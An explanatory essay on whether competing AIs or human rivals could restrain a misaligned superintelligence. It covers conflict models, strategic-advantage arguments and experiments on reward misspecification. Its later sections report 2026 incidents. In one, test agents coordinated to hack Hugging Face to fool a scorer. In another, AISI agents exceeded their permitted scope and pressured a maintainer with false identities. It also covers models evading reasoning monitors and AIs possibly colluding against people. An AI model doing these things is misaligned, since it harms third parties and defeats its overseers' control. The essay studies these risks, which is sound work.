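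The formula depends only on the ratio of the two sides' strengths, so if both become ten times stronger, their chances of winning stay the same. But a conflict between them may do more harm. Two nuclear powers can be as evenly matched as two medieval armies, and a war between them would kill far more people. Rivals might therefore stop a misaligned AI from winning but not from doing enormous damage.

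The outcome also depends on whether the opponents act together. Suppose an AI with a strength of 10 faces twenty rivals with a strength of 1 each, and *m* is 4. If the rivals combine their strength, the AI wins only 6% of the time. If each rival fights for itself, the many-sided version of the formula gives the AI a 99.8% chance of winning. Countries ranked second to tenth in power could often defeat the strongest country if they united, but they rarely do.

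Nobody knows what *m* would be in a conflict with an AI. Jia and Skaperdas found very little research that estimates such formulas from data, even for ordinary wars.

### Surprise, refuges and determination

The formula leaves out surprise. Jia and Skaperdas report that, in Rotte and Schmidt's analysis of battles fought since 1600, surprise raised the attacker's chance of success by about 0.14 and better leadership raised it by about 0.45. Historians judged these factors knowing who had won, which may have influenced their judgments. Surprise could also matter much more in a conflict with an AI, because soldiers caught by surprise usually know they are at war, while an AI's victims might not.

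The simple formula also gives nothing to a side that does not fight. Hirshleifer considered this unrealistic where the losers have refuges, information is poor, or the victor gets tired, because finding and taking everything is costly. He proposed a second formula for such cases, which uses the difference between the two sides' efforts:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x))).

Here *k* plays a similar role to *m*. In one of his examples, a side that makes no effort still keeps about 7% of what is at stake. This is only modestly reassuring, because if its opponent tripled its effort, that share would fall to about 0.04%.

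Weaker sides may also fight harder. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argued that poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the struggle. People fighting for survival might commit everything, while an AI would want to save resources for its other aims. But Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains when strength is decisive enough, so this effect would help people most against an AI that was only somewhat stronger.

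### The first-mover effect

An AI might also grow stronger before its opponents could respond. Yudkowsky (2008) described a first-mover effect, in which the future of intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the nature of the first mind to cross some threshold of intelligence, perhaps the point at which self-improvement sustains itself. He gave the example of humans, who were only slightly ahead of their close relatives, chimpanzees, in reaching a threshold of intelligence but ended up with all the advanced technology.

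If AI development works like this, well-behaved AIs that arrive later will not protect us, so the makers of the first one have to get its safety right on the first attempt. However, the comparison with chimpanzees may exaggerate the danger, because chimpanzees could not copy human inventions, whereas AI developers can study their rivals' products and hire their staff.

Yudkowsky claims that relying on a well-behaved majority works only if no single defector can cause a global catastrophe, and the first-mover effect is one reason for this. The claim also applies when many AIs exist at once. If each AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a defector, a world with a thousand AIs has a 63% chance of containing at least one. This may be tolerable if the other AIs can contain a defector, but if they can't, every new AI adds to the danger.

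Yudkowsky described a worst case in which one bad AI can destroy humanity despite the efforts of good ones. He compared it to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs appears, but thought this balance of abilities unlikely. He also argued that AIs that choose not to improve beyond a fixed level would make no difference unless they were strong enough to defeat AIs without such a limit or prevent anyone from building them.

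### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. To have one, an agent must be able to overcome all others combined. The United States may have come close in the late 1940s, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. But it had few bombs at first, and the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of much of its army and territory. An AI could cause a catastrophe without such an advantage, for example by starting a war that destroyed itself and much of humanity.

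The faster progress is, the more power a given lead in time provides. If two projects double their power every *D* months and one is *L* months ahead, the leader is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as powerful as the other. A six-month lead gives the following ratios.

| Time for power to double | Leader's power compared with the other project's |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
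| 1 week | About 67 million times |

Suppose an agent's rivals are each six months behind it. If power doubles every two years, two rivals working together are stronger than the agent, but if power doubles every month, even sixty are weaker. An agent can therefore gain a decisive advantage if progress is fast compared with the time others need to catch up. It can also gain one if it starts with far more resources than they have.

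Many people expect progress to be too gradual for one AI project to gain a decisive advantage. They think AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, in which growth was continuous and technology spread through trade and theft, and that coalitions will form against any project that gets ahead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave a more than 30% chance that a single AI project would pull ahead. He described his case as an argument from historical analogy, and at best one argument among many.

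The disagreement depends partly on whether copying speeds up as much as invention. If power doubles every 20 years during an industrial revolution, a country ten years ahead of the next will be 1.4 times as powerful. If everything happens a hundred times faster, the leader will be about five weeks ahead and still only 1.4 times as powerful. But if its rivals need a year to copy its work, the leader will be 32 times as powerful. Secrecy, a shortage of chips or the time it takes to build a factory could slow copying.

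Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, model the race between two AIs more directly. The first AI disables the second if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second AI's development trails the first's. Suppose that preparing an attack takes 30 days, preparing a defence takes 3, and the lag is 15 days. The second AI will be ready after 18 days and will survive. If the attack takes only 6 days and the lag is 60, it will lose before it can start preparing. The time each AI takes to develop cancels out if it is the same for both, so slow development doesn't by itself prevent one AI from winning.

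More rivals make victory harder, because the attacker has to win all of these races. If it had a 90% chance in each and the results were independent, it would have only a 35% chance of beating ten rivals. An AI that didn't know whether it was in the lead would also have more reason to defend itself than to attack. However, the model assumes that some attack can permanently disable anyone who hasn't prepared for it, which is much of what critics of the argument dispute.

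### Hanson's case that many will share the growth

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single project could get far enough ahead that its rivals could not hold it back. He debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2008, in a series of blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and its members used their own tools to develop better ones. But they never became radically productive. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

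Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. A project that works in secret loses most of that help, but if it works openly, rivals can copy it. Hanson thought that leaks of information and shared technical standards were the main reasons farming and industry had produced victories that were less one-sided than those of some earlier innovations. One such earlier case is our form of life, which seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth.

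Yudkowsky agreed that such factors matter but thought AI would differ in several ways. An AI can build its improvements directly into itself and then use them to make the next ones. Engelbart was willing to share the mouse with other scientists because they had similar values, but AI projects with different values have less reason to share. An AI that took over poorly defended computers could also keep other AIs from using them.

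Engelbart's failure is only weak evidence about AI, because his tools helped human engineers who still had to do the thinking. Hanson's point about small insights is harder to dismiss. An AI with millions of copies might do the work of a whole community of toolmakers, but it would still have to learn how its inventions worked when customers, soldiers or factory workers used them, and its rivals could watch them being used.

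### Whether better technology favours attack or defence

Rivals of similar strength can restrain an AI only if defence is possible. Yudkowsky worried that an attack usually takes less sophisticated technology than a defence against it. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, people used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine, and no shield can stop a nuclear explosion, so countries rely on the fear of retaliation. These examples show that defences often come late, though vaccination did eventually eradicate smallpox. A long delay would be much more dangerous if an AI could attack within weeks.

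The balance can also change as both sides improve. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite work by Garfinkel and Dafoe on this effect, which is easiest to see in computer security. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender are equally likely to find any given one. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw the defender missed.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Attacker's chance of getting in |
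|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 1% |

Better tools for finding flaws help the attacker at first, but they help the defender once hardly any flaws remain. The defender gains this advantage only if its tools are as good as the attacker's. An attacker that finds 99.9% of the flaws will almost always get in if the defender finds only 90%. Giving defenders early access to the most capable systems could therefore make a large difference.

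The result may not carry over to other kinds of attack. A software company can repair millions of computers overnight, but a country needs months to vaccinate its population, even after a vaccine exists. Defenders could gain the advantage in computer security while attackers kept theirs in biology, and an AI would probably attack where defences were weakest.

### Law, trade and deterrence between unequal agents

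People live peacefully beside others whose values they dislike, partly because each would lose something if the law broke down. Hanson has argued that law could also keep the peace between AIs and people with different values. A misaligned AI would not need to care about people to live peacefully with them, as long as it had enough reason to respect their property and keep its agreements.

Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, thought that AI would weaken one of the foundations of this arrangement. He argued that the social contract, the rights and duties that members of a society accept, has gradually moved towards equality because people have roughly equal intelligence and because they have social feelings such as sympathy and guilt. Machines far more intelligent than people would end this rough equality of intelligence. For example, a person can know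 only about 200 others well, whereas a machine that knew everyone could predict and manipulate politics. Hibbard concluded that governments should regulate what such machines value, since designers can choose a machine's motives but not human nature.

The law protects people who cannot defend themselves, such as small children, but stronger people enforce that protection, often because they care about the children. This example supports Hibbard's view that the strongest agents' values matter. It does not show that law could restrain an agent stronger than everyone who enforces it.

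Whether an AI has reason to keep the peace depends on what it expects from peace, victory and defeat. Following the approach of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, one can say that an AI will attack if

P × (value of victory) + (1 − P) × (value of defeat) > value of peace,

where *P* is its chance of winning. The table uses the contest formula with *m* equal to 1 and invented values, with victory worth 100.

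| Value of peace | Value of defeat | Chance of winning it needs | Strength it needs, compared with its opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 60% | 1.5 times |
| 90 | 0 | 90% | 9 times |
| 60 | −100 | 80% | 4 times |

Trade increases the value of peace. Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that legal rights could give AIs a reason to trade with people. An AI that can own property and enforce contracts can keep what it earns, whereas one that expects its owners to delete it has little to lose by attacking. Such rights would also be risky, because a misaligned AI could use its earnings to become stronger.

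Punishment makes defeat worse. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, describe the related theory that military spending may deter conflict by increasing its expected cost. However, *The strategy and technology of conflict* reports that, in a bargaining model, the probability of conflict sometimes rises and sometimes falls as the cost increases.

Proponents can reply that law restrains only those who need others or fear them. In each row of the table, a strong enough AI will attack. Peace would be safer if even the winner of a war lost a lot by fighting. If a war destroyed half of what the AI wanted, victory would be worth only 50, and the AI would prefer a peace worth 60 however strong it was. But a much stronger AI could probably win with less destruction, so this protection might weaken as the AI's power grew.

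The gains from trade might shrink too. Someone who is better than another person at everything can still benefit from trading with them, but this doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but most farmers preferred to use the land that had fed their horses for something else. Similarly, an AI that no longer needed human workers might gain more by taking people's land and energy than by trading with them, unless someone could make it pay for what it took.

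An AI might also have more reason than a person to think about the distant future. Garfinkel and Skaperdas, in *Economics of Conflict*, note that longer time horizons can lead to conflict instead of a settlement. A ruler who expects ten more years in power may not think a destructive war worthwhile, but an AI that expected to last for thousands of years could benefit from winning for much longer. Patience also makes a profitable peace more valuable, so the effect depends on whether victory would permanently remove the need to share or to guard against rivals.

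### Whether AIs would side with one another

Many people think a balance of power would protect humanity, because no single AI could overpower the rest if many companies and governments had AIs of similar strength. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers this a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about new technology, but not if AIs share an interest in defeating humans and are willing to cooperate. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of the AIs compared with those of humans.

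He compares the situation to a revolution, in which rebels mostly avoid hopeless attacks until they can act together. There might be warning signs, but the change from peace to fighting could be quick. AIs could also deter people from attacking them. Karnofsky imagines a group of AIs acquiring property, weapons and human allies until governments hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today.

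Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more hopeful, and tentatively judge a world with many AIs safer than one in which a single AI defeats all the others. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats the rest, there is a 10% chance that the winner is on humanity's side. If many survive, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people may also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept, though, that people could die as bystanders in wars between AIs.

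A weak ally is valuable only if its help can change the result. Suppose that two rival AIs each have 45% of the world's power and humanity has the other 10%. Each AI needs humanity's help to gain a majority against its rival, so people can bargain with both. If instead three AIs have 30% each, any two of them have a majority without humanity, and humanity's 10% cannot change the result. A balance between AIs could therefore last a long time and still leave people with no influence over it.

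Karnofsky's reply depends on the AIs being willing to cooperate. Copies of one system might well share goals, but AIs from different makers might have goals that conflict with one another's as much as with people's. An AI that wanted to fill the world with paperclips would gain little by helping one that wanted to fill it with something else. Such AIs could still agree to divide what people owned, but each would then have to trust the others not to attack it next.

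Drexler questions whether advanced AI has to consist of agents that could take sides. He expects it to provide a wide range of services, each completing limited tasks with limited time and resources. A translation system could know a great deal about history, chemistry and human motives, but it would only turn one text into another. Some services would be agents, including some used in warfare. Drexler still expects leaders to make the most important choices themselves, because they would not want to give up their power and because strategy develops slowly enough for them to decide. Keeping those choices would be harder if a rival let its AI decide and gained an advantage by acting sooner.

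## What current AI systems show about capability and harm

If two agents have the same flaw in their goals, the more capable one should eventually do more damage. Existing AI systems can test this step in the argument, though they are too weak to test a later one, whether rivals could hold back a superintelligence. The more capable agent may do more good at first, because pursuing a proxy goal often gives people what they want until the agent pursues it hard. A fair test therefore keeps the flaw fixed and raises the agent's ability far enough that pursuing the proxy conflicts with what people want.

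A more capable model may also have fewer flaws, because a company that builds one usually changes the training too and may correct some of the old faults. Total damage depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how much harm it does each time. Suppose a new model's greater ability makes each incident three times as damaging. If it misbehaves half as often as the old model, total damage rises by half, even though counting only incidents would make the new model look safer. If it misbehaves a tenth as often, total damage falls by 70%.

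### Agents trained on flawed goals

Researchers can keep a flaw in an agent's goal fixed by writing the goal themselves. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested nine flawed goals this way in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, a diabetic patient's blood sugar, and an Atari game about flying a plane along a river. They rewarded the agents for a proxy goal and separately recorded how well they did on the true one. To vary ability, they mainly changed the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also tried longer training, finer control and better information.

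In one traffic simulation, an agent controls some of the cars joining a motorway. People want short journeys, but the agent's goal is a high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road instead. This raised the average speed, because the cars already on the motorway greatly outnumbered those waiting to join, but the average journey took longer because the waiting cars were stuck. The change came suddenly at a certain network size, and Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt call such a jump a phase transition.

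| Flaw in the goal | Goals tested | True score fell | True score fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right things, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong measure, or something left out | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Measures only part of the area that matters | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The prediction held for five of the nine goals. More ability sometimes helped in the Atari game, where agents whose goal was to survive while shooting as little as possible flew better with larger networks. They also earned more points in the real game because they passed more checkpoints. But under a goal that gave too little weight to smooth flying, longer training first raised the true score and then lowered it, even though larger networks had done no harm. A goal that seems safe as networks get larger can still fail as training gets longer.

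Two of the five failures are also debatable examples of harm. In the epidemic simulation, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Their true score fell because it also included the political damage from restricting people before there were many visible signs of illness. In the blood sugar simulation, the more capable agents reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin, so the treatment cost more. Many people would accept either trade-off. The traffic results are better evidence of harm, because drivers don't want to be stuck waiting on a slip road.

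The study suggests that designers may not notice such a flaw in time. In most of the settings, the proxy and the true score tended to rise and fall together, yet agents still found ways to raise the proxy at the expense of the true score. The researchers also built automatic detectors that compared each agent's behaviour with that of a trusted agent. Every detector did badly on at least one task, where it ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 50%.

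### Pursuing a proxy too hard

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second AI that predicts which answers people will prefer. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement, and it makes mistakes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimizing a language model's answers harder and harder for such a proxy's score. They treated the scores of a fixed "gold" reward model as the true ones, in place of human judgements, and trained other reward models to imitate it.

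A simple way to pursue the proxy is to generate *n* answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. Let *d* measure how far this moves the results from the model's usual answers (it is the square root of a statistical distance called KL divergence). The true score roughly follows

true score = d × (α − β × d).

Here α sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's mistakes start to matter. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and scores the model's usual answers as zero.

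| Answers to choose from (*n*) | *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The answer the proxy scores highest out of 24 million is no better than the first one the model wrote. In a search that large, the top-scoring answers are mostly ones that score well because of the proxy's mistakes.

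The decline in these experiments was smooth, unlike the jumps in the traffic simulation. Gao and colleagues could predict where the true score would peak because α and β changed regularly with the size of the reward model. But they used a 1.2-billion-parameter language model throughout that comparison, so it shows the effect of one model pursuing a proxy harder, or pursuing a better proxy, not the effect of a more capable model pursuing the same proxy.

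*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that researchers have since found the same rise and fall in models trained directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It also notes that Gao and colleagues did not find a law for how the result depends on the amount of preference data. Such a law would help developers decide when to stop.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists stopping early among the remedies that limit an AI's capabilities. Stopping early is easy in an experiment where a gold model can score every answer. Outside the laboratory, people have to score the answers, and they may not notice the peak in scores until the model has passed it.

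### Systematic and random errors

These experiments gave the agents a goal and rewarded them for pursuing it. The argument also assumes that a powerful AI would pursue its flawed goal consistently, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, question whether it would. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too heavy makes a systematic error, while a scale that gives a different reading each time makes random ones. They split an AI's errors in the same way:

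error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, and variance is the random part. Models usually answered each question at least 30 times. A model that always chose the same wrong answer would have an error-incoherence of 0, and one whose errors were all inconsistent would have an error-incoherence of 1.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. They answered science and general knowledge questions, repaired software, and responded to questions about AI safety. When they reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their errors was random. Even among repeated attempts at the same question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones, though about as accurate. Telling a model to reason for longer usually made it slightly more consistent, so unusually long reasoning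 may partly be a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong.

Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. As the networks grew, they learned the right target faster than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers conclude that advanced AI may fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

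Systematic error can fall even as random error makes up a larger share of the total. For example, if a small model's error consists of 60 units of bias² (systematic error) and 40 of variance (random error), and a larger model's consists of 10 and 20, the random share grows from 40% to 67%, but the larger model has less error of both kinds.

Random errors can still do more damage when an agent has more power, but they are unlikely to add up to a plan for gaining more of it. They are also easier to correct. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, though the bias stayed the same. However, averaging can't correct an action the agent has already taken, such as sending a payment or deleting a file.

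The finding applies least to the situation the argument describes. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and believe that the models' training goals had no meaningful flaw for those tasks. They divide bias into two parts, which are how far a model departs from its training goal and how far that goal departs from what developers intended. Better models should reduce the first part and the variance, but not the second part, so the researchers worry that flawed training goals would account for most of the error wherever developers specify goals badly. Their results therefore give much more reason to doubt that a model will acquire a stable goal by accident than to doubt that it will pursue a flawed goal it was trained on.

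### The attack on Hugging Face

For several days in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents pursued an aim nobody had intended. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software when some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

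OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

The 700 were nearly 60% of the agents that were communicating, but that figure is not how often such agents misbehave. The group was at most about 6% of the agents OpenAI had launched, and many had found the others while looking for ways to cheat, usually because a fault in the test had made their own task impossible.

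The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had found a way to produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR understands, the agents attacked another company to get round a check that OpenAI had not set up. They were aiming for a passing score, which fits the definition of a misaligned goal, as the definition does not require malice.

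Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks in order to gather information for the others. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. This cooperation makes Karnofsky's worry that AIs might cooperate against people more plausible, but these agents had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, since they were all trying to fool the same scorer.

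The agents were capable enough to break in and had enough access to reach a real target. The harm was limited partly because their aim was narrow and wider damage would not obviously have served it, and partly because they ran out of time. Activity declined after many of their runs ended on 12 July, and METR does not know why so many ended at once.

METR's account has limits. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts. The records also missed some of the communication. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published account, but METR states that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to the conclusions.

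### Unsanctioned actions in British tests

People did more to stop a second incident that month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked agents to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
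|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The table appears to show a rate of 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to what either model would do elsewhere because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's long effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

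In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no resulting harm in the real world.

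The agent had plenty of access but slightly less ability than it needed. AISI considers the margin narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. A more persuasive agent with the same aim might have got its code accepted. The argument predicts this, but AISI did not observe it.

Several decisions by the testers contributed to the misbehavior. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without leaving the permitted area, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed several systems as off limits but did not explain how agents could use the internet. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that its targets were real.

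This uncertainty matters even more in four incidents that Anthropic has examined. Testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but they had connected it to the internet by mistake. An agent that believes it is attacking a simulated company may have no wish to harm a real one. Such a case shows how a capable agent can do harm when it has access to real systems, but it is much weaker evidence of the agent's goals. Anthropic searched its other transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

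Smaller breaches of the rules are common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published a week before AISI discovered its own incident, reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI warned that the consequences could grow as models improve, even if the models don't cheat more often. A more capable model might choose methods that are harder to detect and do more harm when they work.

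### Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems rely on. The targets were simulated, so the attacks could not harm anyone.

In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions while browsing or doing office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that one simulation produced 34 serious warnings about Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 about Sol. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

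Both sets of results could be right. They cover different work, and the number of attacks a model carries out can depend on its ability as well as its inclination. If testers count only completed attacks, for example, the result depends on both:

share of runs with a completed attack = share of runs with an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

Astra is a much better hacker than Sol. The security company Irregular tested both models on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, and from 15% to 30% on medium ones. The table combines the success rates on easy challenges with invented figures for how often a model tries to attack.

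| Imagined model | Runs with an attempt | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 14% | 3% |
| Newer model, more able but no more inclined to attack | 20% | 63% | 13% |
| Newer model, more inclined to attack but no more able | 90% | 14% | 13% |

The two newer models complete the same number of attacks, but one is a better hacker and the other tries far more often. The table shows only that we can't infer from a rise in completed attacks whether ability or inclination has changed. It does not estimate what Sol or Astra did in AISI's simulation, because Irregular's challenges differed from it.

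Counting failed attempts would help separate ability from inclination, but not completely. A model might try an attack only when it expects to succeed. Attempts could then become more common as its ability rose, even if its goals had not changed.

A cleaner experiment would vary the ability of a single model. AISI has found that agents' measured capability changes when they can use more computing power. Testers could therefore run one model on the same task with a low and a high limit on computing power, then compare the damage. The model's training would be the same in both runs, but the higher limit would also give it more chances to misbehave.

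The number of serious warnings also depends on how many tasks a model does. The 34 serious warnings about Astra amount to about one in every 1,600 tasks. If Sol had done the same number of tasks, Astra's rate would be a little under half of Sol's. But if customers then gave Astra ten times as much work, it would produce almost five times as many serious warnings as Sol.

### From these systems to a superintelligence

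The agents in these incidents ran on computers that people controlled, and people or the test set-up ended the runs. According to METR and AISI, the agents were mainly trying to pass a test or finish a task. Nobody has tested an agent that could keep itself running against determined opposition, let alone one that could overcome every government and company combined.

Extending these trends to a superintelligence could underestimate or overestimate the danger. The traffic agents' behaviour changed abruptly between small and large networks, so someone who had studied only the small ones would not have predicted the change. A superintelligence might behave worse than the trend suggests for the same reason. It might also behave better, if developers used what they learned from weaker systems to give it a goal without the old flaws. The incidents probably exaggerate the risk from ordinary use,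 because the testers had set hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and in the AISI and Anthropic cases had removed the usual safeguards.

Test results may also become harder to interpret as models improve. Researchers can count only the misbehaviour they detect, which they do partly by reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that models like Astra could evade this monitoring when testers told them to, though perhaps mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. A test that finds no misbehaviour is fairly good evidence that the model behaved well during the test if it cannot hide its behaviour, but weaker evidence if it can. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at hiding its behaviour.
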